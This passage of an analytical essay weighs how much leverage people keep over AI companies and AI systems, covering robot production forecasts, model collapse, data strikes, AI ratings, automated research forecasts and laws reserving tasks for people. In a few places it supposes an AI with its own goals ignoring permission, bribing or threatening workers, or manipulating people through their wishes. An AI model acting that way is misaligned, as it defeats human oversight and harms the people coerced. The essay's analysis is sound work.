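### Why Cotra and Lee disagree by decades

Cotra expects self-sufficient AI within ten years and Lee's median estimate is fifty, but Lee agrees that once companies start to mass-produce a good robot, its cost and production are fairly predictable. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. In the table, production that doubles every year from today's level reaches 100 million robots a year in 11 years, which is within his range.

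Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about when scaling up could begin. If scaling up takes 10 to 20 years and the whole process takes 50, the prototype Lee has in mind is roughly 30 to 40 years away. Cotra thinks robot bodies may already be nearly good enough. If so, better software could turn existing robots into useful workers, and much of the scaling would already have happened in factories that now make robots for theme parks.

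In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also predicts that once AI has taken over AI research, the resulting systems will learn physical skills from far less data than today's need. The main task would then be to build enough robots and put them to work. She thinks companies will automate physical work at the same time as software, because a shortage of chips makes it profitable to expand chip production. Lee isn't convinced that people are the bottleneck in chip factories.

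Lee uses self-driving cars to warn that the last few percent of reliability can take unpredictably long to achieve. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled about 99 percent of situations correctly, and it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent. Waymo's cars now work, but the company still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to run them in more cities. An AI system with its own goals might not wait for permission, but it would still need factories to build robots.

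Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might direct people and robots to develop tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, that could do people's work instead, possibly before humanoid robots were good enough. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to replace people, but he thinks it might require a completely different technology that took decades to develop. Neither can point to much evidence about these alternatives, so they widen the range of plausible dates at both ends.

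Cotra and Lee each said what would change their mind. Cotra would expect self-sufficiency later if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years, or if machines didn't take over more of the work in the AI stack. Lee would expect it sooner if the price, capability and ease of repair of robots improved faster than he expects. He said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

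Shipments roughly tripled in 2026, which counts against Lee by that last test, though it would count for more if most of the robots were doing ordinary jobs. Apple's results also make it hard to believe that the software will take another thirty years. But Meta's cable robots were still slower than technicians after more than a year of trials, as we would expect if Lee were right. The best remaining case for a late date rests on the limits of robots' hands, their durability and the variety of places where they would have to work.

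### When robots build robots

Humanoid production can grow quickly now because it is tiny and can draw workers, motors and chips from a much larger economy. At some point it would need more workers than it could hire, unless robots did that work too. Counterpoint Research reports that Tesla and Figure AI plan production lines on which robots help build robots.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, expect AI to direct human workers at first. This might raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace those workers and build more robots and factories. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that this robot economy could double about once a year with current physical technology and AI doing all the thinking. They expect better technology to shorten the doubling time.

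The annual doubling that Hadshar and Davidson describe covers everything the robots need, including the mines and power stations. Shipments of humanoids alone have been growing faster than that. Today's world economy takes more than twenty years to double, while one that doubled every year would be about 1,000 times larger after ten years.

Their first stage is also when companies and states would need workers most, since each worker would produce far more with AI's guidance. That might give workers a great deal of leverage over both for a few years. But most workers would be following instructions and easy to swap for one another. They would also be building the machines that would replace them, much as Butler predicted in 1863.

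### The last one percent

Lee thinks automation will usually pair people with specialised machines, which he expects to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while people carry, unload and repair. A robot bolted to a factory floor can do most of a task more cheaply and reliably than a humanoid can, if someone brings it the parts. People will still do the rest because it consists of many small, unrelated tasks, and designing a machine for each would cost more than hiring someone to do them all.

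This would leave the company just as dependent on people. If a robot does 99 percent of the work but nobody brings the parts, production still stops completely.

The remaining workers could have more leverage over their employer than their predecessors had. Suppose a site has 100 technicians who each earn $68,000 a year, and machines take over the work of 99 of them. Doubling everyone's pay would have cost $6.8 million a year before, but now it would cost $68,000. A stoppage would still cost as much as it did before, so it makes sense for the employer to give the last technician what she asks for. The few security guards who could disrupt so much cargo in Los Angeles and Long Beach were in a similar position.

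She has this leverage only if nobody else can replace her. At first, 99 former colleagues know the job and may want it back. Her position might improve after a few years, as they forget the details or move away, but the company could also pay two or three people to stand by, which is cheap when a site needs only one worker.

Partial automation therefore tends to concentrate leverage among fewer people, and most would lose it. The 99 who left can no longer stop the site, so nobody has to concede anything to them. This would be less of a problem if companies used the savings to expand, as Lee expects. A company that built 100 times as many sites would need as many technicians as before, though it might run short of electricity or chips first. The remaining workers would be in a weaker position against an AI system with its own goals, because a few people are easier to bribe or threaten than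 millions.

How long people keep the last 1 percent of the work depends on the kind of machine that could replace them. Saving the last technician's wages at one site would never justify spending $10 million on a specialised robot, but a general-purpose robot that could do the leftover work at 10,000 sites would save $680 million a year in wages. That is why Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the work that specialised ones can't do, and why Lee treats humanoids as the main development to watch. He thinks people will keep an essential role if specialised machines keep improving but few humanoids take ordinary jobs. If companies can put humanoids into a growing share of jobs, he thinks that share could reach 100 percent after a decade or so.

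## Human data and human judgment as inputs to AI

Even if robots did all the physical work, AI systems might still need people for their knowledge and judgment. People write text and make recordings, usually for one another. Some rate AI systems' answers or show how an expert would do a job. Others decide what is worth doing, such as which experiment an AI company should run next. AI-written text, AI-generated ratings, and AI research agents now give companies a partial substitute for each of these.

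This leverage is mostly over those companies. An AI system with its own goals would need new data only to improve or keep up with events, because a trained system keeps working without it.

### Learning from machine-made text

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that companies would use up the world's public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. If AI systems couldn't learn from AI-generated text instead, new human writing would be scarce, and writers could sell it.

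In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues seemed to show that models trained on their predecessors' output gradually lose information about the original data, starting with whatever was rare in it. They called this model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

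Sampling explains why rare things go first. Suppose one in every 10,000 words that people write is a particular technical term, and each model learns from a sample of 10,000 words. The chance that the term is missing from the sample is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

When each AI model is trained only on the previous model's output, later models can't recover anything that one model's training sample left out. Each model also makes its own mistakes, which later models copy.

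But companies don't have to throw away the human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth model's error is ten times the first's. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds

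1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first model's error. Small language models and image generators also stayed stable in their experiments. Accumulating data means training on more of it each time, and a follow-up, *Collapse or Thrive?*, found slow degradation when every generation used the same amount. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found only minor damage when they kept a tenth of the original text.

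Model collapse therefore gives writers little leverage. A company can avoid it by keeping the human text it already has, which costs almost nothing to store. Synthetic text can also be better for training models than what people happen to write. It made up about 40 percent of the training data for Phi-4, a 2024 Microsoft model that scored higher on science and maths questions than the larger model that had helped produce the synthetic text.

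No model can work out from old text what happened last week or how patients responded to a new drug. People who can supply new facts keep some leverage, though sensors and automated laboratories can also supply some of those facts.

### Problems that a program can mark

In mathematics and programming, AI systems can improve with very little new human data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that learned to reason by trial and error. It tried each problem several times, a program checked the final answers, and training made the better attempts more likely:

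credit for an attempt = (its score − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be ones it solves only some of the time. On a mathematics contest for American school students, the model's success rate rose from 15.6 to 71 percent without any human-written solutions at this stage. But it had already learned from trillions of words of existing text, and people had written the problems.

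In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues also removed human-supplied problems from training. Their model invents programming puzzles, runs code to find the answers, and practises solving the puzzles. On average it did better at coding and mathematics than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had chosen.

This works only where a program can tell a good answer from a bad one. In medicine, law or consulting, companies still pay experts to write examples and marking schemes, and the market for this work was large going into 2026. In October 2025, investors valued Mercor, which recruits such experts, at $10 billion. It was paying about 30,000 contractors more than $1.5 million a day in total, at an average of over $85 an hour. That comes to about 35 minutes a day per contractor, so most of them must work only occasionally.

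Demand has also moved towards rarer skills. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 general data annotators and said it would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold.

These specialists probably have less leverage than their pay suggests. An AI company can keep using an expert's worked examples after she leaves, whereas a data centre needs its technicians every day. If 900 radiologists refuse to explain their reasoning and 100 agree, the company may get everything it needs from the 100.

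### Data strikes

Once people have supplied data, they can't withdraw it the way they could withdraw their labour. In May 2024, some users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, deleted or defaced their own answers after the site made a deal with OpenAI. Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended some of the users. Even if the deletions had lasted, AI companies would still have had the copies they already held.

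*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways people can use their future data as leverage. They can refuse to supply more (a data strike), supply misleading data, or give their data to a competitor instead.

Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against film-recommendation systems in *Data Strikes* (2019) and concluded that large strikes could make the recommendations noticeably worse. In a 2021 simulation by Vincent and Hecht, users gave their data to a small competitor. In some cases, data from 20 percent of users brought the competitor 80 percent of the way to the original company's best performance.

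Helping a competitor is so effective because the first data a system gets are worth far more than the last. For the same reason, a strike against a company with plenty of data is hard to win. Researchers at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that part of a language model's error shrinks in proportion to the amount of training text raised to the power 0.28. If people withheld some of that text, this part of the error would grow as follows:

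| Share of text withheld | Increase in this part of the error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 90% | 91% |

This assumes that the strikers write much the same things as everyone else. A small group that knows something nobody else has written down could do more damage, as could all the speakers of a minor language.

Website owners have also tried to keep their text from AI companies. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that restrictions added within a single year covered about 5 percent of the text in a widely used collection of web pages, and at least 28 percent of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Many of these restrictions are only requests, which a company's software can ignore.

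A lawsuit can make a company pay for data it has already taken. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle authors' claims over pirated copies. It had to destroy the copies but not its models. Anthropic already had the books, so the authors' leverage came from copyright law.

### When AI rates AI

Companies long relied on people to teach language models which answers are helpful. Raters compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the language model learned to write answers that the second model scored highly. In 2022, Anthropic replaced the human ratings of harmlessness with ratings from an AI system that followed a written list of principles, but kept human ratings of helpfulness.

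AI ratings have worked well in training. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee and colleagues trained one model to summarise text using AI ratings and another using human ones. People preferred the summaries from the model trained on AI ratings to those of an untuned baseline 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the model trained on human ratings. The researchers estimated that AI ratings cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

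In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide which pairs of answers to send to human raters and which to an AI rater. A model trained on the resulting mix of ratings to judge answers scored 7 to 13 percent better on a standard test than one trained on either source alone. Human ratings helped most on requests that were moderately complicated or raised moderate safety concerns. This suggests that companies will still need human ratings, but fewer of them, and will choose more carefully which answers people rate.

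Even expert raters may be needed only once. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors to write about 48,500 marking criteria. An AI model then applied the criteria and agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. DeepSeek went further when training a model to write mathematical proofs. Experts marked some early proofs to train an AI marker, and by the last two rounds of training, AI did all the marking.

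Raters have had little success using their leverage. WIRED reported in September 2025 that a contractor had dismissed more than 200 raters of Google's AI products during a dispute over pay and conditions. Internal documents suggested that the contractor was using the raters' work to train an AI system that could replace them.

### The last human job

In Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, the business-school academics Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar claim that telling AI what people want will be the last human job. They imagine an AI system that decides how much salt to put in each mouthful of someone's dinner. To get the amount right, the system would have to experiment on the diner, perhaps in simulated realities. They compare this to the chess computer Deep Blue, which needed Garry Kasparov to test what it could do.

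Tuncdogan and Acar have a point, because people are authorities on their own wishes in a way that no one is on a practical subject like plumbing. But that doesn't mean anyone needs those people. For example, few people are paid to describe their dreams, although they know them better than anyone else does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) offers a way to calculate what your answer would be worth. Suppose an AI system wants to please you and has a plan worth U to you, where U may be negative. If it asks first, it goes ahead only when you want it to. Writing E for an average over what the system thinks U might be:

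value of asking = E[the larger of U and 0] − the larger of E[U] and 0

Suppose an AI system estimates that a plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to you and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead without asking is worth 2 on average. Asking first is worth 6, because the system can drop the plan if you object, so your answer adds 4. If the system puts the chance that you'll like the plan at 99 percent, your answer adds only 0.1, which may not justify interrupting you. If the system's objective gives no weight to your preferences, your answer has no value to it, however uncertain its estimate of them is.

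AI systems can often become surer of what a person is like or would say without asking that person directly. In 2015, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared people's answers to a personality questionnaire with predictions from their Facebook likes. With about 300 likes, a computer judged someone's personality as well as their spouse did. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own when asked again two weeks later. The model still needed the interviews, but they took far less of each person's time than a career would.

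People's wishes also change, so a system that served them would have to keep checking what they want. That might give people some work for a very long time, but it would give them little leverage, because someone who refuses to tell a helpful system what they want mostly gets worse help.

A company that sells things has more to lose if people don't say what they want, but it can also learn from what they buy. An AI system trying to manipulate people would also benefit from knowing their wishes, and people would make the manipulation easier by revealing them.

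The last-job claim is therefore plausible only if AI systems, or the people who control them, already want to serve everyone else for some reason other than the job itself.

### The people who choose the experiments

AI researchers have more leverage over AI companies than the people who write or rate text do. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of employees protested. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. These employees changed what their companies did, whereas electricians have so far won mostly money from the AI boom.

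They could do so because they were hard to replace. AI now does a growing share of their work, but mostly the part that comes after someone has decided what to try. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" in September. The intern can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

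METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, estimates AI systems' time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

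The same month, METR examined progress inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

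Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress had mostly continued at its old pace.

The result of a small experiment is broadly consistent with METR's estimate. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either an older or a newer Anthropic model. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

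Both results, however, describe people working with AI, so they are only indirect evidence that AI could do research alone. If AI makes each researcher twice as productive, the company loses more when one leaves. For now, the acceleration may be increasing researchers' leverage. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. That fits Restrepo's prediction that workers may be paid the most shortly before AI can do the last of their tasks.

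### Forecasts for 2027 and after

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier in response to METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic. They estimate that AI alone is making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even under their most aggressive model, there was less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

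They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

| What they extrapolate | When the superhuman AI researcher arrives |
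|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| The share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Their full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on data from one company. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast progress that was too fast, judging by the predictions that could be measured at the time. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on these had run at about 65 percent of the forecast pace, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. That is still a good record for such an extreme forecast.

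Cotra's timeline in Planned Obsolescence is slower. She thinks that if all the people vanished from AI research, today's agents would probably get stuck within weeks, though she wouldn't be very surprised if they could already make a little progress alone. She expects them to reach adequacy, the point where they can make such progress, within a couple of years. Parity, when losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the people, might take another couple of years. AI companies would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, and she expects supremacy, when people only get in the way, within one more year.

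Researchers could keep some leverage past the AI Futures Project's milestone, since a company that preferred its AI systems to its staff might still want both. Cotra's earlier definition of "full automation" allows for this, because it requires only that firing all the technical staff would slow the leading company's progress by less than 25 percent. A slowdown just under that limit could still make a company negotiate when its rivals are close behind.

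Cotra has also found progress hard to predict. In January she guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March she decided that this was much too low, because a model had already been measured at about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

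### Work that nobody can score quickly

One reason to expect human judgment to remain necessary for longer is that AI systems learn more easily from tasks whose results can be checked quickly. A model can attempt a million maths problems in the time it takes to find out whether one research direction was a good idea. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a clear acceleration in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

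METR's November tests included some of these tasks. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the best designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and the best recent ones "borderline above the bar", though the latter rating is hard to reconcile with none being useful. AI systems are behind on this work but still improving at it.

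Results from ordinary research work are also less impressive than benchmark results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Their time horizon on real work is therefore probably around two hours, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's tasks.

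The agents succeeded at 79 percent of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of writing code to run finished models. A program can test much of that code, so the difficulty of checking the work can't fully explain the difference.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks have misled forecasters. Naam measures the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September, 133 times his estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. When he compares the same models, the gap is 33-fold.

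How much this matters depends on whether the gap is growing. If real work were always 33 times harder for AI than benchmark tasks and both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would be only about 18 months behind:

3.6 × log₂(33) ≈ 18

Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October, so the delay could be much longer. But an 80 percent reliability threshold is sensitive to flawed tasks. If a fifth of a company's tasks were impossible as described, even a perfect worker would fall short. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

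Statisticians have looked for flaws in the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long tasks take people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. At the current pace, a 2.3-fold error would move a forecast by about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises the more awkward problem that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, whereas difficulty rises steadily after that. Some of the early growth in time horizons was therefore easier to achieve than it looked. Lifland and colleagues had already moved away from time horizons in August, partly because nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace programmers.

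Research judgment may also be easier to turn into a checkable task than it seems. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues asked human experts to pick which of two research ideas had worked better, and gave the same task to an AI system they had trained on the results of thousands of earlier comparisons. On ideas about language processing, the system was right 64 percent of the time. The experts were right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance.

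Coming up with the ideas is harder to test. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out an idea from either a person or an AI system. Reviewers had rated the AI ideas higher on paper, but those ratings fell much more than the ratings of human ideas once the ideas had been tried. The models in that study are now old, but its method is worth repeating with newer models because it measures what companies still rely on people for.

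### From research to robots

If AI takes over research before physical work, technicians may lose their leverage sooner. The cost of replacing them depends on how good robots are, and improving robots is a research problem. Apple's robot arm became much more capable when the general AI model controlling it improved, even though the arm itself didn't change.

The effect depends on how much of the research has to happen in the physical world, where motors take weeks to wear out and factories take months to build. Suppose a robot good enough to replace technicians is 30 years away at today's pace, which is roughly what Lee's estimates imply. If a share p of that time goes on physical work that AI can't speed up, and AI makes the rest s times as fast:

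years needed = 30 × (p + (1 − p) ÷ s)

| Share of research time that is physical | Thinking twice as fast | Thinking ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 22.5 years | 16.5 years |
| 90% | 28.5 years | 27.3 years |

Automated research should therefore bring robots much closer if they mostly need better software, but make little difference if the obstacle is years of testing elbow motors. Cotra and Lee disagree about robot bodies along similar lines. AI could also reduce the physical share, for example by testing designs in simulation or running thousands of trials at once, so the last row is probably too pessimistic about robots.

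The order in which jobs are automated also affects how much leverage people have when they withhold their work. Today, researchers who thought automating the power grid was a mistake could refuse to work on it, and if enough of them refused, the project would stall. If AI systems did the research and followed their owners' instructions, the grid's technicians could rely only on their own refusal.

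## Legitimacy, and tasks the law reserves for people

A grid technician's refusal matters less once a machine can repair the grid, but a juror's refusal still matters however capable machines become, because a verdict counts only if jurors give it. An AI system might predict a jury's verdict perfectly, but the prediction could not send anyone to prison. The same is true of votes, signatures on contracts and some titles. Since a better machine can't supply these, replacing people here means changing the rule, getting around it or finding somebody else who will sign.

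The need for legitimacy and the laws that reserve tasks for people give humans leverage mainly over companies and states, which need permits, enforceable contracts and obedient officials. These constraints restrict an AI system with its own goals only while somebody can enforce the rules against it.

### Rule by consent

The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that governors "have nothing to support them but opinion", since the people they govern could always overpower them. He accepted that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but said the sultan still had to persuade the mamelukes, the soldiers who enforced his rule.

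In a 1919 lecture, the sociologist Max Weber gave three reasons why people accept orders as legitimate: custom, devotion to an exceptional leader, and belief in lawful rules. He added that the officials and soldiers who carry out the orders also want pay and status.

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this line of thought into a strategy. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that rulers get their money, expertise and police from people who obey them, so a government falls if enough people stop cooperating. In Manila in 1986, crowds blocked the tanks that President Ferdinand Marcos had sent against mutinous troops, soldiers refused to fire, and Marcos fled within days.

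Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested the idea on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them attempts to remove a government or end an occupation. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. Part of the difference may be selection, because people are more willing to risk peaceful mass protest when a government already looks weak. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that the success rate for nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had dropped to below 34 percent.

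Sharp's mechanism fails when the ruler can replace the people who refuse to obey. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government removed him and sent in other units, which killed at least several hundred people. The peace researcher Johan Galtung argued that a ruler who doesn't need the protesters can ignore them, so they have to win over people the ruler does need. Automated police and weapons would reduce the number of people a ruler needs, and enough of them could replace even soldiers like the mamelukes Hume's sultan relied on.

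A government therefore needs its subjects' consent largely because it needs some of them to do things. If machines did those things, people's consent alone might give them little leverage.

### What the law requires now

The best-known rule on human involvement is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

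Nobody has to approve each decision, except mainly when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities on the grounds that this requirement is disproportionate.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Out-Law's *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the delayed duties. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and some other high-risk systems have until 2028.

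American copyright law requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that his AI system had made on its own, as Bomboy (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The Copyright Office refused, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. Declining to hear a case sets no precedent, and the Court could still take up the question in another one, as Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create* (2026) points out. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* therefore goes too far when it describes the Court's decision as essentially applying the rule nationwide.

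The rule also requires less than it seems to, because people can still copyright work they made with AI's help, as the law firm Sterne Kessler notes. The appeals court did not decide how much they have to contribute. In 2025, the Copyright Office registered an image made up of AI-generated pieces because a person had selected and arranged them.

A third group of rules denies AI systems legal personhood, the status that lets people and companies own property, make contracts and go to court. Legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills on AI personhood or consciousness since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed them, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*. The Idaho and Utah laws stop government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, as Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports. Tennessee's law excludes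 AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

Other bills are more specific. One in Ohio would deny AI systems legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition*. In Kentucky, a legislator wants to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

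These laws help keep a person or a company answerable for what an AI system does, but they don't reserve any work for people. They may also be easy to get around. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law already lets someone put a limited liability company under an AI system's control and then leave the company with no human members. The AI would not be a legal person, but it would in effect run one. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this arrangement.

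AI personhood could also weaken accountability. Solum (2026), in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, reprints a summary of Claudio Zucca's argument that AI entities with legal personhood would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a business among many of them and leave each with very little money to pay for the harm it caused. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose AI personhood outright and recommend, among other things, control by natural persons. Salib and Goldstein, who want AI systems to be able to make contracts, would give up some accountability in the hope of peace between humans and AI.

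### Credit for machine-made mathematics

Mathematicians already keep the credit for work they don't do entirely themselves. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that language models can produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician. Abrishami (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*) found that the share of preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, when 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

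In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) called on mathematicians to keep credit and responsibility with humans. More than 2,600 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), most publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors, on the grounds that a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. The Association for Computing Machinery requires each author to be "an identifiable human being" (quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*).

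AI companies follow no common practice in crediting authorship. OpenAI named only itself as the author of a paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, in his own name, "working with Claude". On 2 December, Anthropic listed Claude as the author of a paper on the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). Go Check Yourself ran the formal version of the argument through three proof checkers, and it passed all three.

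The Riemann proof shows that people can be responsible for much more than they understand. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Someone reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish it. Alpöge can take responsibility for the proof, but he has to rely on Lean, the proof-checking program, to know that every step is right.

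In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes a stricter test that subtracts from a person's credit whatever standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the person did it by hand. The person still gets credit for contributions such as choosing the problem, creating concepts and taking responsibility for the result. A better model could take over the first two. Responsibility might stay with people, but if it were all that was left, a mathematician's name on a proof would be largely a formality.

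Mathematicians have won some concessions over credit. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI corrected its announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, to acknowledge Spanish researchers' contribution.

Protests also changed a student contest at Caltech. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic agreed to give the organisers $1 million in computing credits, and OpenAI promised to match it, so that 100 teams could use AI to work on open problems. Several thousand people signed a letter of protest, partly because they feared AI companies would take credit for the students' work. Both companies withdrew, and the organisers decided that the teams should look for new proofs of old results instead.

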